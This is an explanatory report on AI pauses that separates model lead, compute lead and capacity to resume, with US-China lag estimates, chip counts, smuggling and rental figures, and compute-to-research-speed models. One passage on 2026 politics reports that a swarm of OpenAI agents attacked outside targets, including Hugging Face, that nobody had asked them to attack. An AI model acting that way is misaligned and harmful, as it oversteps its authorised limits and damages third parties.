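# Model lead, compute lead and the capacity to resume after an AI pause

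## What does it mean to be ahead in AI, and what would a pause stop?

An AI pause is a halt to training AI models more capable than the best existing ones. People may keep using existing models. Proposals for a pause mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A small number of companies in the United States and China build these models with very large numbers of specialised chips. A state or developer that observes the pause is a participant. A state that stays outside it and keeps training is a holdout.

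Suppose American developers pause, Chinese developers do not, and the best Chinese model eventually matches the best American one. The American companies still own several times as many chips as their Chinese rivals, still employ the people who built their models, and have research they have not yet turned into products. A ranking of models would show a tie, while a count of chips would show a wide American margin. A government could not learn from either measure how soon the American companies could pull ahead again if they restarted. Public debate about pauses tends to use the word "lead" for model quality, chip supply and the ability to pull ahead again. The same problem would arise if other countries were in the two roles, for example if China paused and a third state did not.

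### What the chips do

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The long first stage, pretraining, can occupy a big cluster of chips for weeks or months. During inference, chips run the finished model to answer somebody's question. Research experiments are mostly small training runs. Researchers use them to test many ideas and find the few that work before committing a cluster to one big run.

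A developer can use the same chips to serve customers, do capability research or do safety research, because all three involve much the same kind of arithmetic. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of an agreement to pause, divides a developer's computing power ("compute") among these uses and counts big training runs as capability research. In the model, a developer at full speed puts half its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and the remaining 45 percent into serving customers. These shares are assumptions, not measurements, but real developers also have to choose between the uses, since compute spent on one is unavailable for the others. Developers would still have their chips if training stopped. They could use them to serve more customers or do safety work, then return them to training on the day the pause ends.

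AI models now do part of the research, so inference and research are no longer clearly separate. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) points out that more compute means more AI models doing research and more experiments in parallel. A pause that permits unlimited inference therefore also permits some capability research, unless its terms rule that out.

### Three leads

The deployed-model lead is the difference in capability between the best models that each side has in use. Benchmarks measure this lead, and customers notice it. The compute lead is the difference in the working AI chips that each side controls and has the electricity to run. Resumption capacity is how soon and how fast a paused participant could advance again, given its chips, staff, tools and stored research.

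The United States' lead over China is already much larger in compute than in deployed models. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States is a few months ahead in research and development and has about nine times as much compute, a gap that would take China years to close. In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called compute the most important ingredient for frontier models. Chinese developers have still stayed close to the frontier. According to The Decoder, Anthropic attributes this partly to their smuggling chips and using American compute through data centres in other countries.

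A follower can also rely partly on the leader's work. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models (train its own on their outputs), steal their weights or copy the methods behind them. Stealing the weights could erase the deployed-model lead overnight, but it would leave the lead in chips unchanged.

A developer's capacity to resume can differ from both its model lead and its compute lead. A developer that owns a huge stock of chips might still restart slowly if it has promised most of them to customers and its best researchers left during the pause. Another developer, with fewer chips but an intact team and a tested design for its next model, might begin training within weeks. Outsiders would find this difference hard to see, since no benchmark measures how ready an idle team is to resume. In Gan's model, where both countries pause and keep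 adding chips, the capability gap stays the same while each side's ability to make a secret advance grows. Gan concludes that the visible gap is "a poor measure of the time to respond".

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

Gan separates three measures of the deployed-model lead that people often conflate. The capability gap is the distance between the leader and the follower on a common scale. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped advancing today.

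An invented example shows how the capability gap, the calendar lag and the time needed to catch up can differ. The leader scores 100 points on a test and has been gaining two points a month, while the follower scores 88. The capability gap is 12 points, and the calendar lag is six months because the leader passed 88 six months ago. The follower has also been gaining two points a month, but only one comes from its own research. The other comes from diffusion, meaning that the follower reads the leader's papers, distills its models and hires its people. If the leader stops and diffusion closes a twelfth of the remaining gap each month, diffusion adds one point a month at first, half a point when the gap is six, and almost nothing near the end, when there is little left to copy. The follower therefore needs a little over eight months to reach 100.

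Catch-up time can be shorter than the lag. If the follower again starts 12 points and six months behind, but new chips let its own research advance at three points a month from the day the leader stops, it catches up in under four months.

After a leader halts, the calendar lag can grow even while the follower is catching up. Four months after the halt, the slower follower described earlier has climbed to about 95 points, a level that the leader reached two and a half months before stopping. The lag is therefore about six and a half months, longer than when the pause began, although the gap has shrunk from 12 points to about five.

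A one-month lead also doesn't always represent the same difference in capability. Gan's full-speed scenario takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the second half of that progress takes only about three months. A three-month lag therefore amounts to half of the total progress at the end of the period, but only a small fraction of it at the beginning.

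### What different pauses freeze

Proposals called pauses, or discussed alongside them, would stop different things. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that blocks only training runs above agreed thresholds. The pause in Gan's model stops all capability research but lets safety research continue. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American innovation policy think tank, opposes a proposed ban on AI data centres. The table shows the likely direction of each measure's effect if participants adopt only that measure while the holdout keeps training and adding chips.

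| What participants stop | What they may still do | Deployed-model lead | Compute lead | Resumption capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a set size | Small experiments, inference, safety work, buying chips | Shrinks, though small improvements to existing models slow the loss | Can keep growing | High: chips and tested ideas both pile up |
| All capability research | Inference, safety work, buying chips | Shrinks sooner | Can keep growing | Mixed: more chips, but few new ideas and perhaps a rusty team |
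| Chip purchases | Training and research on the chips they own | Holds at first, then weakens | Shrinks as the holdout buys | Limited to the existing stock |
| Data centre construction | Training and research at existing sites | Holds at first, then weakens | Shrinks once existing sites are full | New chips wait for buildings and power |
| Release of new models | Training and research inside the company | Shrinks in public use, while unreleased models improve | No direct effect, though lost revenue may slow purchases | Very high: a better model is ready to release |
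| Nothing, but research runs below full speed (pacing) | Everything, with less compute for research | Depends on the two sides' relative speed | Can keep growing | High: teams and tools stay in use |

The entries for resumption capacity are the least certain, because they depend on what happens to staff and unpublished research. The entries for compute depend almost entirely on whether chips keep arriving. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes how a paused developer that keeps receiving chips restarts with more compute than it had when it stopped, and then passes later milestones faster than it would have without the pause. That is reassuring for a participant worried about a holdout, but anyone worried about losing control of AI would see a danger, known as an overhang, because the unused chips could permit a sudden jump in capabilities.

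A ban on data centres has nearly the opposite effect. It lets training continue but slowly erodes the participants' compute lead, the asset they would most want if a holdout caught up. IFP objects that such a ban would slow AI research and also deny new computing resources to every other use.

### Halting and pacing

Much of the debate in 2026 has been about pacing, which means running frontier research below full speed without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Parrack's example is a cap on the compute that companies use for research, while deployment continues as before.

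Beyond that, "pause" is a loose term. IFP calls it vague and proposes a conditional version, which would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies to move chips and staff into inference, new applications or safety work if research crosses a threshold. AI might still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today. The industry also hasn't settled on what to measure. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) list three candidates: the capabilities of models, the allocation of compute, and the split of resources between deploying current models and developing new ones.

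A holdout that keeps advancing will catch up with a leader that halts, if the halt lasts long enough. If the leader only slows down, as it would under pacing, the holdout may never catch up. In the simplest version of Gan's model, a leader stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, leaving aside whatever the follower copies.

It can be hard to tell a pause from pacing in real cases. In November 2026 Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement and calls the delay a pause in its title. One company delaying one training run looks more like pacing, and in the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".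 *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes that line and disagrees with it.

### Why governments are arguing about it

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down. By mid-September it had nearly 1,400 signatures, according to Leicht and Singer.

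The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios, published a much more ambitious proposal the same month. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to Gan's summary, the two governments agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI is at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

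In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two, if spent well on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger.

House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected at once. Johnson said that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China, and Bessent also stressed staying ahead. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) reported both remarks and quoted the reply of Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, that US companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing as fearmongering,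 though Leicht and Singer suggest that its position may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

Amodei accepts part of the officials' objection. On 6 December, he said that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). He called the chances of that "very low", "but we should try". Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

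Johnson's "edge" could be any of the three leads, and the United States would not lose all three at the same rate under a moratorium. It would lose its deployed-model lead if American developers stopped training for long enough. It would lose its compute lead only if American companies also stopped adding chips, or if China found a way to add them much faster.

### A case to work with

A simple case illustrates these arguments. The participants have more compute than the holdout, whose calendar lag is six months on the day they pause. The pause lasts 24 months. During that time, the participants do no capability research but continue serving customers, doing safety research and installing chips. The holdout trains at full speed throughout. The frozen frontier is the capability of the participants' best model on the first day of the pause, which the holdout has to match to catch up.

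Gan's calibration also starts from the six-month lag, the middle of a four-to-eight-month range that the AI Futures Project proposed. This figure is a judgement, and a different lag would change the dates. When the holdout would catch up depends not only on the lag but also on how much of its progress has been its own. If it caught up before month 24, it would have the rest of the pause to move past the frozen frontier, while the participants' stock of chips kept growing.

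## How far apart are the best models, and what does a gap in months measure?

The six-month lag in the worked case is a judgement, but several groups have tried to measure the actual lag. Estimates published in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to nine months, partly because people disagree about how good Chinese models are and partly because they use different methods to convert gaps in test scores into months.

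### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score too close to the top to tell apart. As a result, there may be no benchmark that usefully compares a model from 2023 with one from 2026.

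The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. It borrows a technique from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has one number, its capability. Each benchmark has two: a difficulty, on the same scale as capability, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

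1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50 percent. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with capabilities close to its difficulty, but it is nearly useless for separating models far above or below it.

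Epoch AI's calculation uses only test scores, not a model's release date, country or training compute. It finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce those scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale, because other models share tests with each of them. The calculation gives a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each model, and it covers only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent. Epoch AI then adjusts the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150.

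Only differences between scores on the index are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point difference corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the testing organisation METR, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. By that rule of thumb, a model seven points ahead could handle tasks about 2.6 times as long.

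### From points to months

To get the calendar lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on each day and looks up the last date on which the leading American model scored the same or worse. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four months to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

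The nearest equivalent for early 2026 is a comparison between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American models are closed, so this gap is similar to the one between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April, scored 151.6. Google had passed that level five months earlier with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI released a model that scored 159.4 three days after K2.6 came out.

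An earlier comparison by Epoch AI put the open models three months and about seven points behind. Because progress comes in jumps, the gap in months can be shorter than the six months that seven points would take at the frontier's average rate of around 14 points a year. If the leader stays at 150 for a while and then releases a model that scores 157, a follower at 150 is immediately seven points behind. If neither improves over the next three months, the follower will then be seven points and three months behind.

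### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced a much larger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. The company published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked K3 third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. At the time, Fable 5 was 37 days old and GPT-5.6 Sol was seven. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. The new gap was a couple of weeks, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

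The blogger scaling01 disagreed in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) and calculated the lag on two indexes by two methods. One method finds the American models that score just above and just below K3 and counts the months since their release. The other fits a smooth curve through each country's best models and measures how far apart in time the curves are.

| Index | Lag behind the nearest American models | Lag between the fitted curves |
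|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The choice of index matters more here than the choice of method. Tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is good at both. For the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary K3 score of 155.5 from the few results available, with a 90 percent range from 153.9 to 158.2. If the scores of the American models are right, that range corresponds to a lag of about three to seven months.

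K3's preliminary score fell exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, as thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3 was a good model that arrived when the trend predicted, and that the claim that China had caught up depended on tests that suited K3.

### Why the estimates disagree

K3's performance varies greatly by task. The Decoder reported that it scored 1,679 against Fable 5's 1,631 in a ranking based on which web-page code people prefer, the first time a Chinese model had led. K3 got about 39 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models got close to 90. Of Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or very hard mathematics.

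One measure in Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, gives the gap in rating points instead of months. It compares models' ratings on Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and pick the better one. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026), the best American model had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese model had 1,464. CIW concluded from this difference of 39 points, or 2.7 percent, that the gap had "effectively closed".

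The percentage is nearly meaningless because only the differences between Arena ratings matter, as with chess ratings. Adding 1,000 to every rating would change no prediction, but the 39-point lead would then be only 1.6 percent. A 39-point lead implies that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. That margin is narrow, but it reflects which answers people like, and a better model may not win many more votes on everyday questions. The blogger gleech considers Arena a decent test of style but a poor test of ability.

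A US government evaluation in spring 2026 put the lag at about eight months, twice what Epoch AI found for open models at around the same time. Testing with private rather than public questions can produce a difference of that size. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on the nine with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions.

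A likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests or accidentally include the questions in the training data. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models do more of this, in which case the ECI understates the gap. In late 2025 the blogger gleech looked for the effect in a school mathematics competition that sets new questions each year. Western models scored 10 percent lower on the 2025 paper than on the 2024 paper, and Chinese models scored 21 percent lower, although human contestants found the 2025 paper no harder. This is weak evidence, because the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level and it shrank or disappeared in results from two other testing groups. The blogger guessed that the real lag was about 12 months.

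Two models can also earn the same score at very different costs. Chinese developers are known for charging less per token, the fragment of text by which developers bill, but some of their models use several times as many tokens per answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost around a dollar per task, about as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and more than three times as much as GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. A comparison at equal cost would therefore give a different gap from a comparison of best scores. The ECI leaves out model size and cost, and scaling01 argues that this makes the American lead look smaller than it is.

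The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. A Chinese model that is five months behind on the day of its release will be eight months behind three months later if no better Chinese model has been released. The lag shrinks again when one is. A delayed Chinese release therefore makes the American lead appear to grow, even if the delayed model is nearly finished.

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but the launch may slip into 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a news analysis in Tom's Hardware, warned that export controls and the crackdown on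 distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. This is the highest recent figure, but it is a forecast, so it doesn't contradict a measured lag of five or six months.

### How the leader's speed changes the lag

Even with a perfect test, the number of months a follower is behind would depend on how fast the leader has been improving. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. At this pace, a follower seven points behind is six months behind. If the leader had been gaining 28 points a year, the same seven-point gap would be three months.

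Epoch AI estimates that the frontier's rate of growth on the index rose by 90 percent in April 2024. If a follower had stayed a fixed number of points behind, its lag in months would eventually have fallen by nearly half.

Growth in the top score seems to have sped up again in 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had scored about 156 in early February, so the top score had risen about 18 points in nine months, or about 24 points a year. Kimi K3, with a preliminary score of 155.5, was by then about 18 points and nine months behind. At the older pace, an 18-point gap would have been a lag of more than 15 months.

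Nine months probably overstates the Chinese lag, because K3 is no longer Moonshot's best model. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reported that it led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December. At 24 points a year, every two points that K3.1 Pro gained over K3 would reduce the lag by about a month. It would need to beat K3 by about 18 points to match Fable 5.2.

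In the worked case, then, how far a six-month lag puts the holdout behind depends on how fast the participants were improving before they paused. If they had been gaining 14 points a year, the holdout starts seven points behind. If they had been gaining 24, it starts 12 points behind. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that debates about pacing should instead ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down, a calculation for which today's lag is only a starting point.

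Once the leader halts, the lag in months no longer measures how far apart the models are. Suppose the leader has 160 points, the follower has 153 and is six months behind, and both stop on the same day. Two years later neither side's models have changed and the gap is still seven points. But the leader was at 153 points 30 months ago, so the calendar lag has grown fivefold, from six months to 30.

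Under Epoch AI's day-by-day method, a small gain by a follower that keeps training during a halt can even cut its measured lag from a year to zero. Suppose the leader's last release came two months before the halt and raised its score from 156 to 160. Ten months into the halt, the follower reaches 158.5. The leader was last at or below that level 12 months ago, so the lag is 12 months. If the follower's next model scores 159.2, it is within the one-point margin that counts as a tie, and the lag drops to zero. During a pause, it would make more sense to report the gap in points.

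### Released and internal models

These figures compare models that outsiders have been able to test, but companies also have models that only their own staff use. Tang Jie, the chief AI scientist of Z.ai, argued in January 2026 that the gap with the United States "may in fact be widening", because American companies had many unreleased models (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). But Chinese developers had published many of their most capable systems.

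Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, gives some idea of how far a company's internal models can be ahead of public ones. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations. Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, was released to the public on 9 June. scaling01 estimates an ECI of 161 for Mythos Preview, while the best American model on general release in late February scored a little under 157. If the early version was as good as the one announced in April, which is uncertain, Anthropic was using a model about four points better than any the public could test, and the public waited three and a half months for an equivalent.

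This supports Tang's argument about the capability gap, but hidden models have less effect on the calendar lag. K3's lag depends on when American developers passed K3's level, and a hidden model far above that level does not change the date. The time that finished models wait before release can change it. Suppose an American company finished a model at K3's level two months before releasing it, and Moonshot finished K3 one month before releasing it. The lag between their internal models would then be one month longer than the lag between their releases. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month in this way.

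A halt to training would freeze the internal frontier. Each participant would keep the best model it had trained by the first day, released or not, and would resume from there. The public frontier could keep rising for a while if the terms let companies test and release models they had already trained.

If the participants' best public model scores 160, an unreleased one scores 166 and the holdout's best model scores 153, the published gap is seven points but the real gap is 13. If the participants release nothing during the pause, the holdout will appear to have caught up when it reaches 160, though it will still be six points behind. Public rankings could also understate the holdout's progress. If it stopped publishing its best models, it could pass 166 without any change in the rankings.

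## How large is the compute lead, and what does it buy?

Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, but this compares national totals. A leading American company has a much smaller margin over its closest Chinese counterpart, and nine times the compute would not make research nine times as fast. The ratio could also change a great deal over a two-year pause, depending on who keeps buying chips.

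### Counting chips

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) bases the conversion on how many 8-bit arithmetic operations a chip can do each second, so a B200, from Nvidia's next generation, counts as about two and a half H100s. The conversion ignores memory, so an H200 counts as one H100 because the two have the same processor. But the H200 has more and better memory, which makes it superior for inference, according to the Institute for Progress.

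The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses Epoch AI's data, which put world sales since 2022 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The main American cloud providers account for about 16 million of them. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had about 1.9 million at the end of 2025, including 1.2 million it had bought legally or made itself and some 660,000 that smugglers had brought in. The ratio is between eight and nine to one, close to Parrack's figure. This is only a rough check, since the two totals may not be for the same date and the American one includes chips in other countries.

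Other estimates are similar. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the ratio at roughly seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a study that estimates a ratio of about 11 to one, but only if the United States tightens its restrictions on Chinese access to American chips.

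The gap in yearly additions is even wider. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes an estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce 62,000 to 160,000. If a B300 is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, the American figure is 17 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as the whole world had bought since 2022. China's stock grows by more than Huawei's output because Chinese companies also get chips from other makers and from abroad.

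Chips also need electricity. *The Weakest Link*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in 2024 and Chinese ones about 140. That ratio of less than two to one is a poor measure of AI chips because it covers all data centres, including many that do ordinary computing. Power is more likely to hold back the United States than China. Anthropic lists abundant, cheap energy among the strengths of Chinese developers, while the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends on-site solar and wind power for data centres waiting for grid connections.

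### Smuggled and rented chips

Since most chip smuggling probably goes undetected, Epoch AI estimated its volume in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips mentioned in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted doubtful allegations, then scaled up the total by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the chips each sells in a year, allowed for buyers who don't use dealers, and got about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Going from the bottom of that range to the top would by itself lower the national ratio calculated above from almost 11 to one to less than six to one.

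The total has probably grown since. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) said that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That would be enough power for roughly a million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking.

Epoch AI's count leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres outside China, a practice that was mostly legal until recently. The estimate in the blog post on cloud rental ranges from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. If the lower figure is right, counting those chips as Chinese instead of American cuts the ratio to about six to one. If the higher figure were right, Chinese companies would have access to more chips than everyone else renting or running American cloud capacity. But the higher figure is an upper bound, and nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know the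 actual number.

Renting is getting harder. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping these rentals after the release of Kimi K3. By early November, Nvidia was demanding that its overseas cloud partners keep a 51 percent non-Chinese quota (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Later that month, the US Commerce Department closed the rental loophole with a new rule, which Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* calls the department's biggest move on technology controls in Trump's second term. Thousands of Nvidia B300s then reportedly went up for sale, and one seller attributed the surge to the rule (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Closing the rental route may therefore push some of the trade into resale.

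During a pause, it matters who controls the chips a developer uses. If China refused to join, the American government could cut off Chinese customers' access to American cloud companies, but it could not recall smuggled chips already in Chinese data centres. A Chinese developer that rents its chips from American companies may therefore have plenty of compute when the pause begins and much less a month later.

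### What one developer can use

No single company controls all American compute. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, so the national lead is more than twice the lead between top labs.

The margin also depends heavily on which companies one compares. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. But those two Chinese companies are start-ups, and China's internet giants are much richer. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Microsoft's figure is about four and a half times Alibaba's planned yearly average.

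A government could change these ratios by pooling its companies' chips in one project. If the leading Chinese lab's compute is one unit, the leading American lab has 3.5. If the Chinese lab has a fifth of China's total, a pooled Chinese project would have five units, more than any single American lab, even though the United States has 45 in total. If the Chinese lab has more than about 29 percent of China's total, the pooled project would still have less compute than the leading American lab.

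Epoch AI's figures suggest that pooling chips could matter. The 660,000 smuggled chips were comparable to the whole stock of xAI, a leading American developer, at the end of 2025, and made up about a third of China's total. So a project with all of China's chips would have had roughly three times as much compute as xAI.

The pool would be less useful than a single cluster with the same total compute. A big training run works best on thousands of identical chips with very fast connections, and China's chips are a mix of Nvidia and Huawei products at many sites. Small experiments are easier to spread across sites, and Epoch AI finds that most of a lab's compute spending goes on experiments, so a scattered pool could still help research a great deal. But the companies that gave up their chips would have fewer left for their customers.

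### More chips, more copies

The number of copies of a model that can run at a given speed grows almost in proportion to compute, because the copies don't need to wait for one another. If one group of chips can run a thousand copies, nine such groups can run nine thousand. Parrack therefore argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could have about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and military.

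The proportion holds only if both sides' models need the same compute for the same work. If the Chinese model needed half as much, the advantage would fall to 4.5 to one. One side's chips can also run the other side's models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform to spread.

Parrack calls nine to one "something of a floor" and calculates a higher ratio of 17 to one for the compute left after research. In this calculation, China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. Each uses half a unit for research, which leaves China half a unit for deployment and the United States 8.5. This assumes that the United States matches Chinese research only once, but several American labs would each want to do so. If four labs each used half a unit, the ratio would be 14 to one.

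In a full pause, the participants would use no compute for capability research. If they moved all nine units to deployment, the ratio would be 18 to one, though some of that compute would go to safety research instead. A pause would still increase the participants' advantage in deployed copies at first, while the holdout was catching up in the quality of each copy.

### More chips, faster research

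Parrack converts a lab's 3.5-fold compute advantage into research that is "something like 1.9x" faster. The usual way to write such a relationship is

speed ratio = (compute ratio)^exponent.

An exponent of 1 would mean that twice the compute doubles the speed. Parrack's numbers imply an exponent of about 0.51, close to a square root, so a lab would need about four times the compute to go twice as fast. The table shows how much the results depend on this exponent.

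| Exponent | Research speed with 3.5 times the compute | Research speed with 9 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 4.7 times |
| 1.0 | 3.5 times | 9.0 times |

The last column applies only if each country pools all its chips. For competing companies, the middle column is the better guide.

Extra compute helps research less than deployment. A team that can test 100 ideas a week might test 400 with four times as many chips, but it would presumably have tried the most promising ideas first, so the extra 300 would contribute less, and some would duplicate one another. The team also has to see the results of one round before it can design the next, and a large training run takes weeks however many small experiments run beside it.

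The exponent could rise once AI does most of the research. At present, a lab that gets more chips can run more experiments, but its human staff stays about the same size. With AI researchers, more chips would also mean more researchers. Suppose that four times as many experiments would double research speed, and that four times as many researchers would multiply it by 1.5. A lab that quadrupled its chips could then increase both and do research three times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.8. Parrack's figure already allows for some AI researchers, so it may include part of this increase.

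There are also reasons to expect a lower exponent. A thousand copies of one model may have much the same ideas, in which case the thousandth would add almost nothing. Training runs would still take time, and faster thinking would make waiting for them a larger share of total research time. An AI with very good judgement about which experiments to run might need fewer of them, and so fewer chips. The exponent is therefore a rough guess, and today's value may not hold for the period that matters most.

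Epoch AI expects the net effect to favour the side with more chips. It argues that frontier companies will be able to run more of the best AI models on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. Anthropic similarly argues in its May 2026 paper that compute has produced most of the past gains in model capability, and that talent, data and better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of it. Developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict, but executives at those companies also name compute as their main constraint.

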